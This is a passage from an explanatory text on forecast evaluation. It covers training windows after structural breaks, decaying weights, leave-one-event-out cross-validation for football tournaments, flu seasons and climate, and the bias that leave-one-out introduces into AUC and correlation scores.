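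1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test detects no change, train on the whole record.
2. Otherwise, choose a preliminary window by backtesting different starting points, as Pesaran and Timmermann do.
3. Within that window, fit a regression whose coefficients follow straight lines over time, and take their values at the forecast origin.
4. Fit an ordinary regression to each candidate window, and choose the window whose forecast at today's inputs is closest to the forecast from step 3.

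The method does not use the forecast from step 3 directly because forecasts from straight-line fits of this kind can be inaccurate. In simulations by Inoue and colleagues, they did well one step ahead, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the coefficients changed, and they tended to do badly two steps ahead.

The procedure does not require a break date or a rate of drift, but it does assume that change is gradual. Inoue and colleagues applied it to US quarterly data, forecasting from 1984 to 2014, and compared it with a fixed window of 40 quarters. It often lowered root mean squared errors for output growth, by 1.3% to 7.7%, but hardly ever beat the fixed window for inflation at short horizons. This fits their tests, which found unstable coefficients in the output models and stable ones in the inflation models. The procedure also did less well in the recession of 2007 to 2009, which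 they attribute to an outlier. It chooses one window for the whole model, so if one coefficient drifts quickly and another hardly moves, no single length suits both. This problem grows with the number of inputs.

### Combining the two windows

A window either counts an old day in full or leaves it out, but averaging the forecasts from two windows can give old days a smaller weight. Clark and McCracken showed that, after a single break, the best such average combines a forecast trained on all the data since the break with one trained on the whole record. For a mean forecast, the weight on the whole record is 1/(1 + np(1 − p)d²/s²), where n is the number of observations and p is the share of them from before the break. The baker, with 80 days of sales and a rival that opened 20 days ago, would give the whole record a weight of 6% for d = 1 and 62.5% for d = 0.2. The table compares the excess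 squared errors.

| Shift d | 20-day window | 80-day window | Best single window | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.575 | 0.050 (21 days) | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.153 | 0.048 (22 days) | 0.042 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.034 (53 days) | 0.027 |

The combination helps most when the break is small, which is also when its date is hardest to find. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, the main difficulty was detecting and dating the break. When they supplied the true date and estimated only the size, the forecasts were about as accurate as when they supplied both.

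They also tried a more cautious method that doesn't require the date of the break. It fits a Bayesian regression to a rolling window, using the expanding-window coefficients as the prior, which pulls the rolling-window estimates towards them. In simulations with a fairly large break 20 periods before the first forecast, a plain rolling window of 40 observations lowered the mean squared error by 11% on average and beat the expanding window in 84% of runs. The Bayesian method lowered the error by only 5% but beat the expanding window in 96% of runs. When there was no break, it was at most 0.3% worse than the expanding window.

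Clark and McCracken then forecast twelve economic series, including US inflation, stock returns and output growth in the G7 countries, over the periods 1976–1989 and 1990–2003. The expanding window was often the most accurate method, even for series in which earlier studies had found instability. For inflation and stock returns, no other method was materially better in either period, and several had root mean squared errors about 20% higher. For the three-month US interest rate, a ten-year rolling window was 3% worse than the expanding window in the first period and 25% better in the second. The cautious version was 1% worse in the first and 7% better in the second, so it reduced a small loss but missed most of a large gain. That looks like a poor trade-off for the interest rate but a good one for inflation or stock returns. Nobody could have known in 1975 which series would benefit from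 a rolling window, so an expanding window is a reasonable starting point for economic data of this kind, and a rolling window should replace it only if it proves more accurate.

### Giving old data less weight

A forecaster can reduce the weight of old data gradually instead of cutting it off at a fixed age. An observation of age x gets a weight of (1/2)^(x/H), where H is the half-life, so an observation of age H counts half as much as one from today, and one of age 3H counts an eighth as much. With a half-life of 10 days, the baker's excess is 0.097 for the large shift (d = 1) and 0.037 for the small one (d = 0.2). The 20-day window does better for the large shift and the 80-day window for the small one, but the weighted mean avoids the 80-day window's excess of 0.575 for the large shift without using the date of the break.

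Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, used these weights to estimate football teams' strengths. They criticised the world ranking used at the time by FIFA, football's governing body. In that ranking, results from the latest twelve months made up 50% of a team's points, and those from the three years before that made up 25%, 15% and 10%. A match could therefore lose about half its value once it was a year old. Scotland moved from 50th place in August 2013 to 63rd in September and 35th in October. FIFA replaced the system in 2018.

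The best half-life depends on how often the teams play. *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024 via Combined Statistical Learning* (Groll, Hvattum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ley and colleagues tried half-lives from six months to six years for national teams, and that three years gave the best RPS. *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator* (2021) reports that the best half-life for the English Premier League over ten seasons was 390 days. A league club plays 38 matches a season and a national team perhaps ten or twelve a year, so each half-life covers roughly 30 to 40 matches. The variance of an estimate depends on the number of matches, so a team that plays less often needs data from a longer period.

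Groll and colleagues use the three-year half-life but also discard matches more than eight years old. If matches are evenly spread over time, this weighting leaves as much noise as an equally weighted average of the last 6.3 years. The average age of the data is 2.8 years, compared with just over 3.1 for the equal average. This reduction in lag is modest, so much of the benefit of smooth weights is that rankings no longer jump on the anniversary of a match. Ley and colleagues also weight matches by importance, counting a World Cup match four times as much as a friendly. With a three-year half-life, a six-year-old World Cup match therefore counts as much as a friendly played today.

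The forecaster still has to choose the half-life, usually by backtesting several, and the best score among them will make the model look more accurate than it is. Like a single window, a single half-life can't suit every parameter when some change faster than others. A squad's strength may change in a year while home advantage stays much the same for a decade.

### How many past scores to judge a model on

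The training window determines which outcomes the forecaster fits the model to. The forecaster also chooses how many past scores to average when comparing models, and the two lengths can be very different. Suppose the baker's sales rise at a steady rate, and the baker wants to compare repeating the last outcome with using the mean of the last three fairs. Each rule needs only recent sales, but its expected error is the same every year, so scores from twenty years ago are as informative as last year's. The baker should therefore use a short training window but average the scores over many years.

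If the difference between two models changes over time, old scores mislead in the same way as old sales. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, developed a method that chooses the stretch of scores from the data. To compare two models, it takes the difference between their scores on each outcome, and then works as follows:

1. For each k, average the differences over the latest k periods and calculate a margin for noise, which shrinks as k grows.
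2. Compare that average with the average over every shorter stretch. Subtract both noise margins from the gap between them. Whatever remains is evidence that the longer stretch is out of date, and the largest remainder is the estimated bias. If nothing remains, the estimated bias is zero.
3. Choose the k with the smallest sum of estimated bias and noise margin.

For example, suppose the baker subtracts the score of formula B from that of formula A and considers three stretches.

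| Latest weeks | Average difference | Noise margin | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 64 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The 4-week and 16-week averages differ by less than their margins, so the method treats the difference as noise. The 64-week average differs from the 16-week average by 0.45, which is 0.22 more than their margins combined. The method therefore uses the 16-week average, which favours formula B, whereas the average over all 64 weeks would have favoured formula A. With more than two models, Han and colleagues run these comparisons as a knockout tournament.

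They proved that, with high probability, the error of the chosen average is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest error bound over all k, even without prior knowledge of when or how much the process changed. The proof assumes that scores are independent over time and lie within a known range. If scores are autocorrelated, the noise margins would be too small, and the method could treat a chance run of good scores as a lasting change.

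Han and colleagues tested the method on two real data sets. One records the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. The other contains 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai from 2008 to 2023, a market that changed more sharply. The table compares the errors of models chosen by the adaptive method with those of models chosen using a fixed number of recent periods. A period is a week for the papers and a month for the apartments.

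| Scores used to choose | Papers: excess squared error (× 1,000) | Apartments: squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| Latest 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| Latest 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Latest 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method avoided the bad choices in both cases, but so did a fixed stretch of 16 periods, with identical scores. The advantage of the adaptive method is that a forecaster would not have known in advance that 16 was a good number. The experiments also differ from forecasting because Han and colleagues split each period's data at random, so the models trained on some of a month's apartment sales and predicted others from the same month. A forecast of next month's prices would be affected by another month of change, which the method does not estimate.

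### A break after the last test origin

If the rival opens tomorrow morning, every day in the ledger is an old day, so m equals w for any window and the excess is d² + s²/w. For d = 1 this is 1.05 with the 20-day window and 1.01 with the 80-day window, so the shorter window, which adapts faster, is slightly worse on the first day. A backtest that ended tonight, after a long calm period, would have put the excess of the 20-day window at about 0.05. Pesaran and Timmermann assume that no break occurs in the period they forecast. They note that without this assumption, the forecaster would have to consider the distribution from which the new coefficients come. A forecaster can get some idea of that distribution from a long record with several past breaks, and can use it to widen the range of outcomes around a forecast, but not to predict the date of the next break.

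After a structural break, the forecaster can try to limit the number of bad forecasts. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, consider two approaches. One is to monitor the series for a change and, after detecting one, combine forecasts from models that do and do not use the earlier data. The other is to use methods throughout that adapt without detecting a change, such as rolling windows, averages over several windows and exponential weights.

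Monitoring takes longer to detect a small break than a large one. If the baker knows the old level well and s is 1, a shift of one dozen takes 4 days to reach two standard errors, and a shift of 0.2 dozen takes 100 days. The small shift adds at most 0.04 to each day's squared error while it goes unnoticed, but the large one adds up to 1 on each of the first few days. During those days, news that a rival had signed a lease would help the baker more than any choice of window.

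## Holding out a whole tournament, season or election

Suppose the polling error in each state is the sum of a national error, shared by all states, and the state's own error, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecaster trains a model on forty states and tests it on the other ten. The average error in the forty states is close to the national error, so the model can correct for it, and the expected squared error in the ten states is 9 + 9/40, about 9.2. Before the next election, nobody knows the national error, so the expected squared error is 9 + 9 = 18. The test understates the squared error by about half because the model was trained on states from the same election it was tested on.

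Football has the same problem. Greece won the 2004 European championship (EURO), although a German betting agency had offered 45 times the stake on Greece before the tournament, according to odds that Groll and colleagues collected. A model that describes each team as it stood before the tournament has the same values for Greece in all six of its matches. If a shuffled test puts four of those matches in the training data, a flexible model can learn that a team with these values does better than its rating suggests, which improves its score on the other two. Holding out all the matches of EURO 2004 together prevents this.

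### Choosing what to leave out

Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, argue that a forecaster should first define the forecasting task and then leave out whatever data the task will lack. Their example is school grades. If the forecaster leaves out one pupil at a time, the pupil's classmates stay in the training data, so the test measures forecasts for a new pupil in a familiar class. To test forecasts for a new class, the forecaster has to leave out the classmates too, and for a new school, everyone at the school. In their notation, the score is the average of

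log π(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ₍group₎)

where yᵢ is an outcome, the group contains that outcome and everything left out with it, and π is the probability density that a model fitted to the remaining data gives to the outcome. Higher is better. Leave-one-out is the special case in which every group has one member.

The same reasoning gives different units for different football forecasts.

| Forecast to make | Leave out together | Keep in training |
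|---|---|---|
| All matches of the next tournament, before it starts | The whole tournament | Other tournaments, with many of the same teams |
| The next round of a tournament under way | That round and all later ones | Earlier rounds |
| Matches of a team with no international record | All of that team's matches | Other teams' matches |
| A league's next season | The whole season | Other seasons |

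Germany plays in nearly every EURO, so its matches from other tournaments stay in the training data when the forecaster leaves one tournament out. That is correct, because Germany will probably play in the next one too. *The life and death of football team runs* (2026), which models tracking records of two clubs, leaves out a smaller unit, the match date, and has 47 folds. The clubs played each other on four dates, and both played, against different opponents, on another 15. Each fold leaves out all the records from one date, and the inputs are scaled using only the other dates. This is a good test of forecasts for another match by the same clubs, but a poor test of forecasts for a third club.

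When data have no obvious unit to hold out, Liu and Rue use the model to choose which group of observations to leave out. The software ranks observations by how strongly the model's predictions for them correlate with its prediction for yᵢ, and leaves out those at the highest few levels of correlation. The forecaster sets the number of levels. In a simple time series, three levels cover yᵢ and its two nearest neighbours on each side.

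Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models*, show that the choice of held-out group can change which model scores better. They simulated 2,000 surface temperatures that depend on solar radiation. One model was a straight-line regression on a distorted radiation reading. The other was an autoregressive model that used only the temperatures at neighbouring times. They then forecast 1 to 100 steps ahead from 500 successive origins. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

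| Test | Regression on radiation | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.354 | 0.341 |
| Leave-group-out | 0.355 | 0.550 |
| Forward forecasts | 0.334 | 0.800 |

Leave-one-out favours the model that fills gaps better, and leave-group-out favours the one that forecasts better. Leave-group-out still understates the autoregressive model's error, because Adin and colleagues used three levels, which leaves training data only three steps away on both sides. The forward test also makes the regression look better than it would in practice, because the regression uses radiation readings from the period it forecasts. The 500 sets of forecasts overlap almost completely and come from one simulated series, so the example shows that the two methods can favour different models but doesn't measure how often they do.

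### A test on five European championships

Groll and colleagues tested their EURO 2024 model by leaving out whole tournaments. The model predicts how many goals each team will score in 90 minutes from eight inputs, including ratings, market values and bookmakers' odds for the title, and converts these predictions into probabilities of a win, draw and loss. They compared a LASSO regression (which shrinks coefficients and drops weak inputs), a random forest (which averages many decision trees), XGBoost and a weighted average of the three. The data were the 195 matches of the five championships from 2004 to 2020. For each championship, they used the other four to tune the models, choosing settings such as how many inputs a tree considers at each split. They then fitted the models to those four with the chosen settings and forecast every match of the fifth. The table gives the scores over all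 five.

| Forecast | RPS | Results picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | 0.2028 | 95 of 195 |
| Random forest | 0.2016 | 95 |
| XGBoost | 0.2105 | 93 |
| Combined model | 0.2015 | 96 |
| Bookmakers | 0.1973 | 101 |

If about a quarter of the matches were drawn, a forecast of one third for each outcome would score 0.236, so the combined model achieves roughly 90% of the bookmakers' improvement on that score. The bookmakers had an advantage because their odds date from shortly before each match, when they knew the earlier results and the latest team news, while the model's inputs date from before the tournament. However, the model is not independent of bookmakers, since its most important input comes from bookmakers' odds on which team would win the tournament.

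The first weakness is that Groll and colleagues chose the combined model's weights using the same held-out forecasts that give the reported scores. They tried all 231 combinations in steps of 5% and chose 15% LASSO, 85% forest and no XGBoost, based on an average of three measures of accuracy. The choice depended on one match, because mixtures with 10% or 20% LASSO have the same RPS to four decimals but predict 95 results correctly instead of 96. A cleaner test would choose the weights for each championship using forecasts of the other four. The reported RPS would probably change very little, since the forest alone scores 0.2016, but the study provides no real evidence that combining the models helps.

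The choice of inputs probably matters more. Groll and colleagues started with 21 inputs, fitted a forest to all five championships and kept the eight most important, so each held-out championship's results helped to choose the inputs used to forecast it. With eight inputs instead of 21, the RPS fell from 0.2058 to 0.2028 for LASSO, from 0.2035 to 0.2016 for the tuned forest and from 0.2109 to 0.2105 for XGBoost. It rose from 0.2030 to 0.2038 for a forest with its main setting fixed by a rule of thumb. Groll and colleagues preferred the tuned forest partly because of these scores. Dropping weak inputs can help when data are scarce, so some of the gain may be real. But the tuned forest's gain of 0.0019 is about 30% of its original gap to the bookmakers, and the test cannot separate real improvement from hindsight. Repeating the selection inside each fold, without the held-out championship,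 would separate them.

Each model's settings were tuned by ordinary 10-fold cross-validation, which assigns rows to folds at random. Each match has two rows, one for each team's goals, and random folds separate the pair about 90% of the time. They also scatter each championship across the folds. The tuning therefore favors settings that forecast well when the model has seen other matches from the same championship. These settings may be too flexible for a new championship, so the models may be worse than they could have been. This does not inflate the reported scores, because the championship set aside plays no part in the tuning.

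### Training on later tournaments

When Groll and colleagues held out EURO 2008, they trained their models on data from 2012, 2016 and 2020, which nobody could have done in 2008. The defence is that the events are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter and a later championship can stand in for an earlier one.

This requires the relation between the inputs and the goals to stay the same, but the teams can change. Spain was much stronger in 2008 than in some other years, but its ratings before each tournament should reflect that. The LASSO regression on all five championships has only five non-zero coefficients besides the intercept, so later tournaments can affect little more than its estimate of how many goals a given advantage is worth. Groll and colleagues also enter each input as a difference between the two teams, with market values in logarithms, so a general rise in player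 prices cancels out. This argument is weaker for the random forest, which carries 85% of the weight, because a random forest can store much more detail than a regression.

The defence also requires inputs to be fixed before each event. Most of the EURO inputs date from about a week before the tournament, after the teams had announced their squads. Such data can arrive very late. Achim Zeileis, one of the researchers behind a 2026 World Cup forecast, said in a University of Innsbruck report that the final squads had been known for only a few days. The market values for EURO 2004 are an exception, because the website that supplies them published its first values shortly after that tournament. The researchers had to use rough estimates, which hindsight may have affected.

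Even frozen inputs can change in quality. The odds for 2004 come from one bookmaker and those for 2024 from 28. An average of 28 is less noisy, so it should probably get a larger coefficient than a model trained on the early odds would give it. The championship also grew from 16 teams to 24 in 2016. *Football meets machine learning* (Zeileis, 2026) describes a forecast trained on both World Cups and EUROs from 2006 to 2024. Pooling them gives ten tournaments instead of five, but it assumes that the two competitions are exchangeable. The 2026 World Cup had 48 teams instead of 32. The simulation can use the new format, but the model also has to forecast more matches between very unequal teams, and its training data may contain few of these.

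A forward test doesn't rely on that assumption about order, but it leaves less data for training. The table shows both schemes for the five EUROs.

| Held-out EURO | Matches to forecast | Training matches, leave-one-event-out | Training matches, forward test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 31 | 164 | – |
| 2008 | 31 | 164 | 31 |
| 2012 | 31 | 164 | 62 |
| 2016 | 51 | 144 | 93 |
| 2020 | 51 | 144 | 144 |

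The model for EURO 2024 was trained on 195 matches. Leave-one-event-out uses a reasonably similar number in every fold, while the first forward forecast must estimate the effects of eight inputs from only 31 matches. For EURO 2020, the last of the five tournaments, both schemes train on the same matches, so a leave-one-event-out test already includes one forward result that can be reported separately. Groll and colleagues report only averages over all five tournaments.

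With fewer events, both schemes leave little data for training and testing. Groll, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019*, had data from only two earlier tournaments. Leaving out each in turn would give two folds, each with a single training tournament, and a forward test would give one. One way around this is to train on other matches too. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) uses 7,082 matches involving the qualified teams, from January 2010 to a cut-off on 1 June 2026. That gives early forecast origins enough training data, provided that friendlies and qualifiers are informative enough about World Cup matches.

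### Flu seasons

Flu forecasters disagree about training on later seasons. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (2014) forecast each of 15 US seasons with a model built on the other 14. It argues that later seasons "should not introduce too much bias" because the model treats seasons as independent, and that 14 training seasons are close to the number available for a real forecast. The second argument is better. A model that ignores the order of seasons cannot give extra weight to the one just after the test season, which limits how much information leaks from later seasons. But if doctors report more flu-like illness every year, training on later seasons will still improve the forecasts for earlier ones.

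Another argument is that a single prospective season is a noisy test, because new observations arrive only once a week and accuracy varies a lot between seasons. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* uses leave-one-season-out for this reason. It also removes the 2009 pandemic season from the training data. This treats a pandemic as not exchangeable with an ordinary season, which seems right, but the score then applies only to years without a pandemic.

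Morris, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty*, object to training on seasons after the test season because "a deployed system has no knowledge of future seasons". They compared their neural networks with Dante, a leading flu model that trains on seasons both before and after the test season. When they restricted Dante to earlier seasons, they could not train it successfully, and its forecasts were too poor to include. For this comparison, they therefore trained their own networks on later seasons too, and the networks' mean absolute error was 5% lower than Dante's. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024), a thesis on the same work, also reports results for the networks trained only on earlier seasons.

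Dante's failure does not prove there was a leak, because removing later seasons also shrinks the training data. A forecaster could separate the two effects by keeping the amount of training data the same. To forecast season 8 of 15, they could train the model once on the seven earlier seasons and once on seven drawn at random from the seasons before and after it. If the second version forecasts better on average over many seasons, later seasons provide information that a real forecaster would lack. If the two versions do equally well, the model just needs more data.

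*Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) provides the best comparison with a real forecast. Four research teams combined 21 flu models into a weighted average. For each of seven past seasons, they made the individual models' forecasts as if in real time. Later seasons could affect only the weights, which they estimated by leave-one-season-out cross-validation. They had specified five weighting schemes in advance, and they entered the best one in the official US forecasting challenge for 2017/18. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities given to values close to the outcome, so higher is better.

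| Forecast | Leave-one-season-out, 2010/11–2016/17 | Real time, 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen weighted average | 0.406 | 0.337 |
| Next-best weighted average | 0.404 | – |
| Unweighted average of all models in the challenge | – | 0.321 |

The score fell by 17%, but the chosen average still beat all 21 of its component models. The 2017/18 season probably explains most of the fall, because it was one of the most severe on record, with peaks in some regions more than 20% above any seen before. The choice of weights mattered much less, since the four schemes with estimated weights scored between 0.400 and 0.406 in the earlier seasons. Leave-one-season-out identified a good model but overestimated its accuracy. A forward test on the same seven seasons would probably have overestimated it too, since none of them resembled 2017/18.

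*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) uses both schemes. It compares 202 models by leaving out each of ten training years in turn, so that every forecast is based on nine years of data, and then tests the chosen model on later years. It adds that a forward test might have been desirable in the first phase too, with more than about five years of earlier data. Using the two schemes this way makes sense because choosing a model requires only a reliable ranking, for which many folds with equal amounts of training data are useful, while the published estimate of accuracy should come from conditions like those of a real forecast.

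Purely forward tests of flu models tend to be small. *DeformTime* (2024) tests a neural network on four seasons, training on the nine seasons before each one. *Mathematical AI Predicts 40% and 57% Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (2026) refits its model for each season on earlier seasons only, and has 19 test observations from nine seasons. It leaves out 2015–2016 because three of that season's viral groups had no earlier data. A new forecast target may also have only a few seasons of data. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* covers forecasts of flu hospital admissions by 26 to 30 teams a season, but only for three seasons. Leaving out one season at a time would give three folds with two training seasons each, while a forward test would give two folds, the first with only one training season.

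### Yearly climate forecasts

Seasonal climate forecasters have one outcome a year and often only a few decades of good data, so many test their models by leaving out one year at a time. They call a forward test "retroactive". How much the results of the two tests differ depends on how the model handles a changing climate. Suppose a region has 30 summers on record, and their temperatures rise by 0.04 °C a year and vary independently around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. One model forecasts the average of the training summers, and another uses a straight line fitted to them. The retroactive test starts after 15 summers. The table gives expected squared errors in squared degrees.

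| Model | Leave-one-year-out | Retroactive test | Actual error for summer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of training summers | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Straight line | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

For the average, leave-one-year-out gives an error 40% too low, because warm later summers offset cool earlier ones. The retroactive score is 25% too low, because the average falls further behind the climate each year. Both scores are close for the straight line. Leave-one-year-out is slightly too low because most of the years it forecasts lie between training years, and the retroactive score is slightly too high because some of its lines are fitted to only 15 summers. Training on later years biases the score much more when the model doesn't represent the drift than when it does.

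Real climate series also have slow swings that last several years, so a forecaster who leaves out only one year still trains the model on neighbouring years that share the same conditions. This can make forecasts look too accurate, as Bürkner and colleagues found when they applied leave-one-out to annual water levels in Lake Huron. Leaving out a block of years around the test year, as in Liu and Rue's time-series groups, reduces this problem but does not remove the trend.

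### Scoring a forecast of a whole tournament

Forecasters often publish each team's chances of winning the tournament, reaching the final and so on, and a score for single matches does not grade these. Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, point out that match-by-match scoring also lets forecasters revise their views as the tournament goes on. Someone who made Germany a favourite in 2018 could drop it after its early exit at little cost. Their tournament rank probability score applies the RPS to each team's final position:

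TRPS = (1/T) Σₜ [1/(R − 1)] Σᵣ (Oᵣₜ − Xᵣₜ)²

Here T is the number of teams, R is the number of possible ranks, and r runs from 1 to R − 1. Xᵣₜ is the forecast probability that team t finishes at rank r or better, and Oᵣₜ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Suppose four teams compete for first place, second place and a shared third. A cautious forecast gives team A a 70% chance of first place and a 10% chance of second, so team A's cumulative probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8. If team A wins, its part of the score is (0.3² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.065. The table gives the average over all four teams for three forecasts in Ekstrøm and colleagues' example.

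| Forecast | A first, B second | B first, A second |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that A wins and B is second | 0 | 0.250 |
| Cautious, leaning the same way | 0.063 | 0.213 |
| Equal chances for all teams | 0.219 | 0.219 |

The certain forecast does worse than equal chances when the top two swap places, but the cautious one still does slightly better.

The score for a forecast that gives every team equal chances depends on the tournament's format. It is the average of p(1 − p) over the ranks except the last, where p is the share of teams that finish at that rank or better. This gives 0.120 for the 2018 World Cup, which had 32 teams and seven ranks from champion to group-stage exit, and 0.111 for 2026, with 48 teams and an extra knockout round. A score of 0.115 would therefore be better than equal chances in 2018 but worse in 2026. Ekstrøm and colleagues intend the score mainly for comparing forecasts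 of the same tournament. To average it over several held-out tournaments, a forecaster should first subtract the score for equal chances in each.

For the 2018 World Cup, Ekstrøm's model based on bookmakers' odds scored 0.086, and the forecast that Groll, Ley and colleagues (2018) published in *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* scored 0.089. Another model by Ekstrøm, based on Elo ratings, which update a team's strength after each match, scored 0.101. The top two swapped places under the weighted log loss that the organisers of the forecasting contest had announced beforehand, with 0.365 for Groll and colleagues and 0.367 for the odds-based model. Log loss penalised the odds-based model for giving high probabilities to Germany, Brazil and Spain, which all did worse than expected. Neither order is good evidence of which model is better. In Ekstrøm and colleagues' simulations of 32-team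 knockout tournaments with fairly even teams, the score of a forecast based on the true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.019 between tournaments. Much of that variation affects all good forecasts alike, but a gap of 0.003 in one tournament is still very weak evidence.

The score can also give some ranks more weight, for example by counting the champion more than teams that go out early. These weights can decide which forecaster wins. In *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), ten language-model assistants each forecast the whole 104-match tournament before it began, and their ranking depended heavily on the points for the knockout stage rather than on accuracy in single matches. Organisers should therefore publish the weights before the first match, when nobody can tell which forecast they will favour.

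## How removing an event shifts the training average

When the baker forecast each fair's sales from the average of the other seven, the fair with the lowest sales got the highest forecast (13.57 dozen), and the fair with the highest sales got the lowest (12.43). This happens with any data in a leave-one-event-out test because the sum of all the outcomes is fixed, so the higher the removed outcome, the lower the average of the rest. This usually makes a model look worse than it is, though only on some scores.

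Suppose there are G events of equal size, M is the mean of all the outcomes, and m is the mean of the event held out. Then

training mean = (GM − m)/(G − 1) = M − (m − M)/(G − 1)

With G events of equal size, if the held-out event's mean is above the overall mean by some amount, the training mean is below the overall mean by 1/(G − 1) of that amount. Across folds, the two means therefore fall on a downward-sloping line, and their correlation is exactly −1. If the events differ in size, the points may not lie on a line, but the training mean is still on the opposite side of the overall mean from the held-out mean.

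For example, a dataset might contain five tournaments of ten matches each, in which both teams scored in 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the matches. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individual matches uses the training mean as the probability that both teams will score in each one.

| Held-out rate | Training mean | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.450 | −0.250 |
| 0.3 | 0.425 | −0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0 |
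| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.250 |

### Which scores go wrong

The mean squared error of these five forecasts is 0.03125, which is correct for a model trained on four tournaments. As in Stone's calculation for leave-one-out, a forecast from the average of G − 1 other tournaments has an expected squared error of s²G/(G − 1), where s² is the variance of the five rates. Here s² is 0.025 and G is 5, so the expected squared error is also 0.03125.

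Ranking measures are affected differently. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), for which higher is better. Each match in which both teams scored is paired with each match in which they did not, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the forecast gave the first match the higher probability, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fifty matches in the example make 600 such pairs, and the training-mean forecast has an AUC of 0.33. This makes the forecasts look worse than guessing, although each was sensible given its training data. The AUC is low because it compares forecasts from different folds, and the folds with the most goals have the lowest forecasts.

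Correlation has the same defect, since the forecasts and the tournament rates correlate at −1. R², which is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations from the overall mean, is −0.56. It is negative because the benchmark, the overall mean, includes outcomes that were withheld from the forecasts. If the forecaster uses each fold's training mean as the benchmark instead, R² is zero, as it should be.

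The RPS results for the EURO models are averages over single matches, so this problem does not affect them.

### The precedent in climate forecasting

Climate forecasters ran into this decades ago, because they often judge forecasts by correlation and have one outcome a year. Barnston and van den Dool (1993), in *A Degeneracy in Cross-Validated Skill in Regression-Based Forecasts*, investigated why regressions tested by leaving out one year at a time could show strongly negative correlations. Their simulations showed that this happens when nearly all of the data go into training and the inputs barely help predict the outcome. A regression with weak inputs forecasts something close to the training mean, which has a correlation of −1 with the outcomes. Tippett (2010), in a lecture on seasonal forecasting titled *Pitfalls of cross validation*, gives the example of rainfall, where leaving out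 a wet year makes the training mean drier. With 30 years of data, a training-mean forecast has a correlation of −1 but an R² of only −0.07, so how poor it looks depends heavily on the choice of score.

Barnston and van den Dool suggested three remedies. Leaving out more of the data reduces the effect, while treating negative correlations as zero or switching to root mean squared error comes closer to eliminating it. In *Consolidation of Multimodel Forecasts by Ridge Regression*, Peña and van den Dool (2008) used 21 years of Pacific sea temperatures and left out three years at a time, the test year and two others chosen at random. They warn that leaving out three successive years still causes significant problems, especially when there is a trend. This makes sense because neighbouring years in a trending series resemble the test year, so removing them too shifts the training mean further in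 the same direction.

Leaving out two random years along with the test year weakens the effect but does not remove it. If outcomes are independent and the forecaster leaves out P of them at a time, the correlation between the training mean and any one held-out outcome is about −1/√P, or −0.58 for three years. Choosing the extra years at random also leaves the test year's neighbours in the training data, so this scheme lacks the protection against slow swings in the climate that leaving out a block of consecutive years would provide.

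### How large the effect can be

Machine learning researchers rediscovered the problem. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, reported AUCs below 0.3 on random data, even with ten folds. The most complete study is by Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. They simulated yes-or-no outcomes with twenty random inputs each, so every model's true AUC was 0.5, and tested several models by leaving out one outcome at a time.

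| Model | Average AUC on random data |
|---|---|
| Negative of the training mean | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients | 0.23 |
| Random forest | 0.48 |
| Average of the five most similar cases | 0.48 |

The first model is a dummy that forecasts the negative of the training mean. Nobody would use it, but it shows how much information the training mean carries about the held-out outcome. Holding out a "yes" lowers the training mean and so raises the forecast, which means the dummy ranks every "yes" above every "no" without using the inputs. With 250 outcomes, the training mean differs by only 0.004 between the two kinds of fold. But the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so even a difference this small can determine it when the inputs are uninformative. Logistic regression is affected most because its forecasts stay closest to the training mean.

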